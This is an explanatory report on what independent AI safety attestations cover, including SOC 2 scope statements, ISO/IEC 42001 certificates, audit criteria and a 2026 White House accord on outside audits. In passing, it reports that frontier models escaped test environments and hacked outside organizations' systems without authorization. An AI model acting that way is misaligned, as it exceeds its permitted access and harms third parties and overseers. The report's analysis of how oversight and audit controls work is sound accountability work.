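# What an AI safety attestation certifies and what it leaves out

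## What an attestation is and why AI developers are now asked for one

An attestation is a report in which an independent practitioner states a conclusion about a subject measured against criteria. The practitioner, also called the auditor here, is usually an accountant or an audit firm. The subject can be almost anything that outsiders need to trust but cannot inspect, such as greenhouse gas figures, compliance with a loan agreement, or the security of a data center. Attestations grew out of the audit of company accounts. Information security now has its own large body of attestation practice, and a cloud provider may give the same report to thousands of customers.

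Since 2025, lawmakers and governments have called for outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The immediate reason is a series of accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A signed opinion from an outsider would have some value in that situation, but how much depends on the terms of the report, namely which systems the practitioner examined, against what benchmark and over what dates.

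### The parts of an attestation

Standard-setters in different countries define this work in nearly the same words. Under an Indian standard for sustainability reports, reproduced on the tax-law site TaxGuru, a practitioner gathers enough evidence to reach a conclusion meant to increase the intended readers' confidence in the result of measuring a subject against criteria. This wording closely follows the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the general rulebook for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts. The definition has seven parts: a responsible company, a practitioner, an intended reader, a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

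The responsible company is the one that answers for the subject of the attestation. At an AI developer this is mostly obvious, because management runs the controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures that prevent, detect or correct failures. For example, a control might require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). But if a stranger downloads a model and retrains it, the developer no longer clearly answers for its behavior. CAMICO, an insurer of US accounting firms, says that under the American rule, when nobody is responsible for a subject, a party with "a reasonable basis for making a written assertion" may stand in, though it is hard to think who that would be for a retrained model.

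The practitioner must be independent of the responsible company and of whoever commissions the work, if that is someone else. MNCPA's *Providing flexibility to CPAs* explains this requirement for American accountants. Independence means, roughly, that the practitioner has no financial stake in the company and did not design or run the controls under examination. A practitioner can still be independent when the company pays the whole fee, as it normally does.

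An attestation can be competent and thorough and never reach the public, because it may be intended only for certain readers. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, points out that an attestation doesn't need a reader outside the organization, since a practitioner can report to the board on an operation that management runs. American standards use the term "specified party" for a reader to whom the practitioner limits use of the report.

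ICAEW also says that a suitable subject is one practitioners can identify, measure consistently against the criteria and gather evidence about. "The safety of our models" can't be measured consistently, because two competent firms would measure different things. A more suitable subject would be the claim that staff ran the biological-weapons tests in the company's policy before each release in 2026, and that a named executive approved the results. That claim is far narrower than what most readers want to know.

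Criteria are the benchmarks, which can be a published standard, a statute, or the company's own policy. For AI systems, the choice is still wide open. In an interview for Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination starts, in which the vendor works out which risks it is trying to guard against, and the choice of criteria follows from that. The company under examination therefore has a large say in what question the practitioner answers.

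An attestation usually involves an assertion, which is management's own written claim about the subject. *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements* (2020) requires American practitioners to ask for it in writing. Management might assert that its access controls worked throughout the year, and the practitioner then checks the claim. XRB (2014), New Zealand's standard-setter, separates attestation engagements, in which somebody else measures the subject first, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner measures it. American accountants gained a direct option with a 2020 standard that took full effect in June 2022, as Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich explain in *A Review of AT-C Sections 205 and 206*. This option could be useful for AI, because a developer may be unwilling to assert in writing that its model lacks some dangerous ability. A practitioner with the right expertise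 could then test for the ability without that assertion.

In a full examination, the practitioner first gathers enough evidence to obtain reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) that the measurement contains no material misstatement. The practitioner then gives a written opinion on whether the subject accords with the criteria "in all material respects", in the words of *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. "Material" means large enough to change what a sensible reader would decide. A practitioner who cannot get adequate evidence may have to decline to give a conclusion, or resign. The amount of work behind a conclusion varies widely by type of engagement, and one proposal for AI companies grades it on a scale of AI Assurance Levels.

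### Inside a SOC 2 report

The closest working model for an AI attestation is the SOC 2 report, in which US accountants attest to a service company's controls for security and up to four related qualities: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Journal of Accountancy expects assurance reports on AI to resemble SOC reports in several respects, and Supkis Cheek says that most people who present such results to customers already "take a page out of the SOC playbook". These reports don't require a new accounting standard. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes the layers of the American rules: one section for every attestation, further sections for each type of engagement, and subject-specific sections that apply only where relevant. SOC 2 practitioners use the general layers and a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants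 (AICPA), and a practitioner reporting on a frontier developer could do the same.

A SOC 2 report often runs to a hundred pages or more, and its contents come in a customary order.

The report opens with the practitioner's opinion, which takes up a few pages. The practitioner identifies the system and the date or period covered, separates management's responsibilities from the practitioner's own, and warns that any set of controls has limits, such as human error and people getting around the rules. In the fuller version of the report, the practitioner then states that management described the system accurately, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively over the period. A Type 1 report covers a single date and leaves out the last of these. The practitioner judges the controls partly against the company's own commitments to its customers, so two companies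 with clean opinions may have promised quite different things. The opinion ends by restricting the report to readers who know enough about the service to understand it. This is why companies tend to share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and why there is a shorter SOC 3 report for general use.

Management's assertion follows, usually in a page or two. It establishes who made which claim, though it matches the opinion almost point for point and can look like a formality. If the description of the system turns out to be false, management made the false statement and the practitioner failed to catch it.

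Next is the system description, which the company writes. It covers the service, infrastructure, software, people, procedures, data and any significant incidents during the period. It also lists the suppliers the company depends on and the controls it expects customers to operate themselves. The practitioner checks the description against the AICPA's description criteria, but management decides what the system includes, and the practitioner doesn't test anything outside it.

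The tests and results fill most of the remaining pages, in a long table that lists the criterion, the control, the practitioner's test and the outcome. In a typical row, invented here, the control might require the security team to remove a departing employee's access within a day. The practitioner picks 25 people who left during the year and compares personnel records with access logs. The result is either "no exceptions noted" or something like "for 2 of 25 employees, access remained open for nine days". An exception does not by itself prevent a clean opinion, because the practitioner may judge that the company met the criterion anyway, perhaps through another control. A report can therefore give a clean opinion and still list several failed tests, which a reader who stops after the first few pages will miss.

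Some reports close with other information from the company, such as its explanations for the exceptions, its plans, or a table matching its controls to other standards. The practitioner expressly gives no opinion on any of this. This section deserves particular attention in an AI report because a developer could use it to present its own views on how well its models behave alongside the audited material.

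A frontier developer could use this layout almost unchanged, but it would need other criteria, because none of the five SOC 2 qualities covers a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Certificates, model evaluations and internal audits

Technology companies like to display their audit reports, certificates and test results together on one web page, which makes them easy to confuse. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, requires practitioners to write reports on other kinds of work so that nobody mistakes them for attestations. For instance, an accountant who has only helped a client improve its privacy controls should not issue a report expressing assurance that those controls are effective. The rule applies to accountants, but many of the people who examine AI models are not accountants.

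From an attestation, a reader can conclude that in an independent practitioner's opinion the named subject met the named criteria at the stated time.

A management-system certificate concerns how a company organizes itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. A certification body that audits a company against it looks for elements such as an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a method for assessing risks and a routine for correcting faults. The certificate is a page or two long and normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. A reader can conclude from it that the company runs an organized process for managing AI risks within the scope printed on the certificate, but that process can still end with management accepting a large risk. Journal of Accountancy notes that auditors can also evaluate an AI system against ISO/IEC 42001, so a reader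 can't tell from a mention of the standard alone which kind of document they have.

A model evaluation is a test of the model itself. Evaluators might give it hacking tasks, or ask it questions about growing pathogens, and record how it does. The reader can conclude that one version of the model did or did not do certain things under the conditions of the test. This is more direct evidence of the danger than any review of procedures, but it doesn't show whether the company acted on the result or whether customers are using the same version. Assurance work can overlap with evaluation. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects assurance at AI developers to deal with what a system does, and assurance at the businesses using it to deal more with governance. A report's name is also not a reliable guide to which kind of work was done. Supkis Cheek's company calls its product an "evaluation report" because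 "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other employees. In a sound arrangement, they report to the board rather than to the managers they check. The board can learn from their report whether people inside the company, but outside the team in question, found that team's controls to be working. Internal auditors know the systems better than a visiting firm will, and they are there all year, but they depend on executives to act on what they find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The case for bringing in outsiders rests on episodes like that one, although executives can ignore an outsider's warning too.

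### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a short document at the White House that commits them to controls, internal checks, outside audits and a board committee to read the results. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump also signed. Most outlets call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes the text at length, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

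The accord has four commitments, or "layers":

- Each company will run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
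- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement, hear from auditors inside and outside the company as well as from the staff who run the controls, and see that the company deals with what they find.

The third commitment is close to an attestation. It has a subject (the controls), an outsider to examine it and a reader (the board committee), but it lacks criteria. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended, so a company that sets low goals for its controls can easily meet them. The words "or evaluator" also allow a signatory to bring in a firm that tests models but issues no opinion on controls. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish what the outsider finds.

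The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while the accord's text leaves open that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. The article adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. Amodei called the pact only "a start". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought it was the wrong tool and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

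Two months later, on December 3, 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed that by December 31 each would set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then a plan for putting the technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

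Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing an engagement letter on December 31 and still have no report for years. Companies are also due to hire the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due for the controls the auditor will examine. Audit firms often start work before a client's controls are ready, so this need not prevent an audit, but the first contracts may leave the criteria blank or vague. The December wording can also be read as giving the auditor a different job from the one in the accord. Monitoring model safety means watching the models, whereas assessing controls means checking whether the company's own monitoring works.

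Legislators are pushing harder in the same direction. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, describes the state laws of 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. California passed one measure to develop standards for outside verifiers and another to set up a state registry and bar anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia ordered a study of how the state might license such auditors. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, and OpenAI supports parts of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

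Some auditors want rules for themselves as well. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs them, partly because careful audit firms will otherwise lose work to careless ones. This worry seems well founded, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and an auditor that asks for less access and runs fewer tests can charge less and finish sooner.

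### Company D

Company D, a fictional frontier developer with a typical business, helps show what the parties to such a report have to settle.

Company D trains one large model. It owns no data center and rents computing power from a cloud provider, so the weights of its most valuable product are stored on another company's machines. It buys part of its training data from a contractor, whose staff write and grade example answers. Once the large model is trained, Company D's researchers use it to write code and run experiments, possibly for months before any customer sees it. The company then sells access directly, through its website and programming interface, and through a cloud reseller that offers the model to its own business customers. Company D also publishes the weights of a second, smaller model, which anyone can download, alter and run without telling the company.

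Suppose that Company D has made the same commitments as the signatories of the accord and has found an audit firm. That supplies two of the seven parts, a responsible company and a practitioner. Choosing the intended reader is harder because different readers need different things. The board committee needs to know about every control that failed and how badly. The sales team wants a sentence to show customers. The reseller wants to know whether it can rely on Company D's safety testing or must do its own, and state officials may want proof of compliance with a particular statute. A report detailed enough for the board would contain material that no security team would make public, so Company D will probably end up with a long restricted report and a short public summary, much as service companies do with SOC 2 and SOC 3.

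## The scope statement: which models, systems and activities were examined

Company D and its audit firm next have to agree on what the report covers and record it in the scope statement, which identifies the systems, activities, places and dates that the practitioner examined. As with the system description in a SOC 2 report, the company writes most of the statement, and the practitioner gives an opinion only on what it covers.

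### How management draws the boundary

The AICPA publishes nine criteria for the system description. Besides the components, incidents, suppliers and customer controls mentioned earlier, management must describe its main commitments to customers. It must also list the relevant Trust Services Criteria (the SOC 2 benchmarks) and the controls that meet them, and explain why it considers any of those benchmarks irrelevant. If the report covers a period, management must also describe significant changes during that period. These requirements are demanding, but they all apply to "the system", which management chooses.

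Suppose Company D's management defines the system as the programming interface through which business customers send requests to the large model. The boundary would include the servers that answer those requests, the sign-in software, the logs and the engineers who keep everything running. Management could leave out the research cluster, the rented machines where staff train models and test new versions, because no customer uses it.

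That choice also affects which incidents readers learn about, because the description criteria call for management to disclose serious failures in the system. If an unreleased model broke out of a test environment on the research cluster but never reached the customer servers, management would probably not have to mention it, even though accidents of roughly this kind are why governments now want audits.

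Management then names its commitments. Company D might promise customers to keep the interface available 99.9 percent of the time and not to train on their data. The practitioner assesses whether the controls were good enough for the company to keep those promises. If Company D has never promised to stop the model from helping someone grow a pathogen, the practitioner may have no reason to test the filter meant to prevent it.

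Google's older reports have this structure. In the *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report* (2019), Google's management takes responsibility for identifying Google Cloud Platform as the system, describing its boundaries and identifying its "principal service commitments and system requirements". In a June letter, Google (2018) says that the boundary description "identifies the aspects of the Google Cloud Platform System covered by our assertion".

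Practitioners have some influence over the scope before the work begins. The international standard, ISAE 3000, requires them to decide first whether an engagement has a rational purpose, and they may consider whether the company wants to exclude part of the subject, and why. They can refuse a job if the boundary would make the report misleading. This is a weak check on an AI developer, though, because a report on a commercial interface has a good purpose: customers want to know that their data is safe. The report becomes misleading when somebody reads it as a report on the developer's models.

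### Scope under ISO/IEC 42001

The AI management standard likewise leaves the scope to the company. Its scope clause requires the company to set the boundaries of its AI management system and put them in writing. The company must also determine its role, since training models involves different risks from buying access to them.

The company then draws up a statement of applicability, listing the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding each one. An annex to the standard provides 38 controls for comparison, on matters such as impact assessments and the quality of training data. A company can leave out a control if its own risk assessment doesn't show a need for it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company therefore limits what the certificate covers in two ways, by choosing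 which part of its business to include and then which controls apply there.

ServiceNow, a business-software company, publishes the full scope sentence of its certificate. The certificate covers only the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that use its own and other companies' models. ServiceNow holds it "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", under version 1.0 of a statement of applicability (the list of controls) dated August 22, 2025. The scope sentence doesn't include the controls themselves, but readers know which version of the list to ask for.

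Other certificates are easier to mistake for an assessment of a whole company. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) has the client's name, Automation Anywhere, at the top, with no product beside it. The text below states that the certificate relates to the management system "as defined by the scope". The certificate is valid until October 2028 and refers to a statement of applicability from June 2025, which readers also need if they want to know what the auditors looked for.

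EY CertifyPoint (2024) similarly refers readers of Google's information security certificate to a section at the back for the "assets, services and locations" it covers. In Google's quality management certificate, EY CertifyPoint (2026) also warns that the certificate gives no assurance about how well the certified organization performs.

### What the developers' certificates cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish some of their scope wording, and nearly all of it concerns products.

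OpenAI's information-security certificate, under the standard ISO/IEC 27001, covers a management system for its "API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services", according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. Its latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI lists the products in scope in a separate table, *Product compliance status* (2026). In July 2026 the table showed eight enterprise products, including the API and the coding assistant Codex, as covered by the SOC 2 report and two ISO certificates. The table doesn't include the personal ChatGPT plans, any model by name, or any training or research activity. The SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 covered four products, and OpenAI has since widened its audit program by adding more of the products it sells.

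Anthropic lists SOC 2 reports, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface, and deals with its consumer plans on a separate page. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) is more specific about the SOC 2 boundary, describing both the enterprise product and the interface as running in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is the machines and software that serve customers, and developers usually train models elsewhere. The unit examined is again the product, together with the infrastructure it runs on.

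The scope of Anthropic's AI management certificate is less clear. In an overview of its safety practices, Anthropic (2025) describes the certificate as covering "our AI management system". That phrase could refer to a system for the whole company or for a few commercial services, and readers would need the scope sentence on the certificate to know which.

Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Unlike OpenAI's list, it includes a consumer product, the Gemini app, but Google does not name the Gemini models or the teams that train them. For its public SOC 3 report, Google Cloud lists many services, including a group for AI that contains Agent Assist, a tool for customer-service staff. Google Cloud (2026) also publishes a table that lets customers quickly check which types of certificate or report cover each service, but it has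 no row for training.

A certificate can cover models instead. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models. The audit took less than three months, and the certification body, Schellman, found no departures from the standard. The certificate can cover how IBM builds and manages the models, but not what other people do with their copies of the published weights. Company D could seek the same kind of certificate for its smaller model.

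Microsoft's certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models covers a service that hosts models, including some from OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. A business that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft can therefore truthfully say it uses a certified AI service, even though Microsoft's auditors had no reason to look at how OpenAI trained the model.

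### Product, model version, stage or organization

None of this means that a report on a frontier developer has to take a product as its unit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, offer a useful way to compare the alternatives. They sort a developer's controls into three layers:

- Model-level controls deal with the behavior of the model itself, and include tests for dangerous capabilities and filters on harmful output.
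- System-level controls surround the model. They include the security of the weights, limits on who can use unreleased versions, monitoring and incident response.
- Governance-level controls concern decisions, such as who can approve or stop a release and what the board gets to hear.

Gomez and colleagues write about internal auditors, but an outside practitioner faces much the same trade-offs, knows less about the company and has more difficulty getting access.

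A report on one product, Company D's programming interface, would mostly cover system-level controls. It could show whether the company protects customers' data, records how they use the model and responds to abuse. It would probably also be the cheapest option, because practitioners already know how to do this work and customers already ask for it. However, it would leave out the same large model's three other uses, which are on Company D's website, at the reseller and on the research cluster, where staff may give it far more freedom than any customer would.

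When the scope is **one model version**, the practitioner follows that model from training to release, checking what the evaluators found, which safeguards the company added and who approved the result. This scope gives the most direct view of a dangerous capability. Gomez and colleagues also rate model-level audits as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases, and expect the findings to go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around a model's safeguards. Model-level controls do not stop a thief from copying the weights.

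The pace of releases makes this worse. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models twice within about three weeks. A practitioner who needed two months per version would never catch up at that pace. It can also be unclear what counts as a version. If Company D retrains its model slightly or loosens a filter without changing the name, a customer could be using a system the practitioner never examined.

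A practitioner could instead examine everything the company does at one stage of a model's life, whether training, internal deployment or release. Internal deployment is the most interesting choice, because Gomez and colleagues find that external assurance still largely leaves out how companies use powerful models internally before release. At Company D, the practitioner could find out which researchers can use an unreleased model, what the model can reach on the network, whether the logs capture what it does, and whether anyone acts on an alert. These controls change more slowly than the models do, so the report would still be somewhat useful after the next version arrived.

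System-level work can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. The practitioner also needs access to the most secret part of the business, and Gomez and colleagues warn that sharing so much with an outside firm may not be feasible. Training and internal deployment can also overlap, since researchers might start using an early version of a model before its training ends, so the scope statement has to define when internal deployment begins.

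Only a scope that covers **the whole organization** includes the decisions that connect the stages, such as an executive overruling the safety team to meet a launch date. Examining governance alone is surprisingly cheap, because it consists mainly of interviews and documents, and the findings last. But it can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then used. To avoid that mistake, a practitioner has to test technical controls as well, which makes the audit more expensive than any other option. With a fixed budget, a wider scope also means fewer tests of each system.

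Company D would probably get the most from a limited budget by commissioning a report on internal deployment that also covers the release decision. Its customers already expect a product report, and it can hire specialist evaluators to test each new version. Neither the product report nor the tests would examine the months when researchers work with a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

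### The models withheld from the UK institute

A scope statement can accurately describe every model it lists and still omit the most dangerous one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, encountered a version of this problem in 2026. The institute evaluates models rather than issuing attestations, but it also depends on developers, because they choose whether to give it access to unreleased models.

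In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week. Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. This explained why the British testers didn't have the model, but the announcement didn't say who had set the limit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier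 models.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An administration official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it.

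Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company replied to Kelly (2026), whose article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker, because the reports establish that the White House made the request but not that OpenAI withheld Sol or Luna.

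On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the hold, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the institute would keep its access to models before release.

In this case a government pressed the developers, so the choice was not entirely theirs. But the institute had no power to insist, and neither does an audit firm whose client has drawn up the list of models. General statements about outside testing are little help in working out which models were tested. In August 2025 Anthropic named the UK institute among the organizations that had tested its models. That was still true in September 2026, although the institute had not tested Anthropic's newest model.

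A better scope statement would define the models by a rule, such as every model above a certain size that the company trained during the year, instead of by a list of names. The practitioner would then have to check that the company's inventory was complete, for example by comparing it with the cloud provider's bills, where a large training run is hard to hide because it is expensive. To exclude a model, the company would have to say so and give a reason.

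### Two scope sentences for Company D

Company D's management might propose a narrow sentence like this one:

> We examined Company D's controls over its programming interface for business customers, as described by management, from January 1 to June 30, 2027.

A business customer would find this useful, but it leaves out the website, the reseller's service, the smaller model, all training and every internal use of the large model. It also doesn't specify a model version. If Company D replaced the model in April, the sentence would cover the interface before and after the change, even if the practitioner had tested only controls unrelated to the model.

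The board committee might prefer something broader:

> We examined Company D's controls over the training, storage, internal use, release and monitoring of every model it trained or ran, released or not, and the decisions of its managers and board about those models, from January 1 to June 30, 2027.

This scope adds the research cluster and the decision to publish the smaller model's weights. Because it covers "every model", the practitioner must also look for models that management forgot to mention. To sign this, the audit firm would need people who understand AI training, access to Company D's most sensitive systems and a much larger fee.

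Even the broad sentence has gaps. It covers Company D's own controls, but those of the cloud provider and the data contractor are covered only if the report expressly includes them. It doesn't cover what strangers do with the smaller model after downloading it. And because it covers only controls, the practitioner could find all of them in good order without giving an opinion on how dangerous the large model is.

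Company D could make the narrow version much harder to misunderstand by adding a sentence that lists the exclusions: "We did not examine model training, the internal use of unreleased models or the model whose weights Company D publishes." The sales team may not like this sentence, but without it customers have to work out the exclusions themselves from a system description that may run to dozens of pages.

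## The criteria: what the developer was measured against

Once Company D and its audit firm have settled the scope, they have to choose the criteria, which can determine whether the company passes. Suppose 40 researchers, all authorized by management, can copy the large model's weights. The company passes if the criterion is that only people authorized by management can copy them, but fails if the criterion is that no more than ten people can.

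### What makes criteria suitable

Under the American attestation standards, a practitioner may take a job only if the criteria are suitable and available to the intended readers. Suitable criteria are relevant to the subject, objective (free from bias), measurable (different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results) and complete (they omit nothing likely to affect readers' decisions). The international standard, ISAE 3000, applies the same idea with a slightly different list that includes understandability.

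A criterion for the filter that is supposed to stop Company D's model from helping someone grow a pathogen can be flawed in several ways. "The filter answers within a fifth of a second" is easy to measure but has nothing to do with safety. "The filter is state of the art" is relevant, but two competent firms could easily disagree about whether the filter meets it. "The filter blocks 95 percent of the prompts in the company's test set" is relevant and measurable, but it is biased if the company chose prompts that it already knew the filter would catch. Even with a fair test set, this criterion is incomplete for a reader who wants to know how safe the service is, because it ignores any customers for whom the company has switched the filter off.

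Whether the criteria are complete depends on who will read the report. Criteria that omit pathogens can be complete for a business customer deciding whether to send payroll data through the interface, but not for a state official worried about biological weapons.

The four attributes do not require criteria to be strict. A rule that staff must test every new model for one hour before release is relevant, unbiased and very easy to measure. A practitioner could object that nobody should rely on an hour of testing, but the completeness requirement is more useful for identifying missing topics than for identifying low standards. A practitioner can therefore properly accept criteria that an AI safety specialist would consider far too weak.

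Practitioners usually treat criteria as suitable if a body of experts published them after public consultation. A company can also write its own criteria, but then the practitioner has to assess whether they are suitable.

### The Trust Services Criteria

The Trust Services Criteria are the benchmarks for a SOC 2 report. The AICPA's current version dates from 2017 and contains 61 criteria, 33 of which cover security. They describe outcomes and leave the method to the company. For example, one criterion is that the company authorizes, tests and approves changes to its software and data "to meet its objectives".

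The AICPA lists points of focus for each criterion, which are examples of what a good control might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion. This lets the AICPA update the points of focus without changing the criteria. According to EY (2022), it did so in 2022 to deal with new technological threats.

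For a frontier developer, these criteria are strongest on the security of the model's weights. An auditor could use them almost unchanged to test who can reach the weights, how the company approves changes and whether anyone would notice an intruder. Practitioners also have years of experience measuring companies against them. The criteria are badly incomplete on the model's behavior, because a model can give dangerous help without any security breach.

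In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of its SOC 2 criteria that combines overlapping criteria, removes some and adds requirements in areas that need more attention. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that new points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions. The public can comment until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though firms may adopt them sooner.

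Other parts of the SOC 2 framework are also changing. In November the AICPA asked for comments on an update to the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Earlier in the year its Auditing Standards Board issued two drafts revising the attestation standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG is already training auditors to recognize when AI matters to a SOC examination, including when a company uses AI to operate its controls.

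The AI material is still a proposal, and the reported additions on AI are points of focus, which a company doesn't have to address one by one. They also suit a business that uses AI in its service better than a company that trains frontier models. Umesh's list includes prompt manipulation and data poisoning, which concern both kinds of company, but nothing about testing for dangerous capabilities or keeping a model inside a research cluster. As of early December 2026, the AICPA has not issued its own criteria for the safety of frontier models.

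### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI throughout, and an international committee wrote it, so no single developer could shape it in its own favor. But each company sets its own criteria for judging AI risks, and the standard sets no maximum acceptable risk for the auditor to check against. If Company D rates the chance of pathogen misuse as low and a rival with a similar model rates it as high, both can conform as long as each followed its own method.

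AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out tasks on their own. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers certification, auditing and insurance for agents. Schellman, the certification body that audited IBM, describes AIUC's founders as experts from Anthropic and names the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organization MITRE as partners that helped develop the standard.

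In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on a certification that the two organizations call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The AICPA is in effect using a private company's AI criteria while it revises its own.

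An unsigned online guide titled *AIUC-1* divides the standard into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The last covers catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. Certification also involves testing the agent. Fieldguide (2026), a maker of audit software that obtained the certificate, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. This account comes from the company's announcement of its own certification, but if it is right, AIUC-1 is the most measurable of the four sets of criteria considered here, because two firms that run the same scenarios on the same agent should get similar numbers.

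Its objectivity is harder to judge. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so AIUC has a reason to set demanding requirements, but it also sells certification and has a reason to keep customers happy. Buyers of agents have a lot of influence too, since the consortium that helps shape the standard includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies, according to KPMG. They will probably worry most about an agent that leaks their data or deletes their files. Harm to people who never bought the agent is likely to get less attention, despite the standard's section on society.

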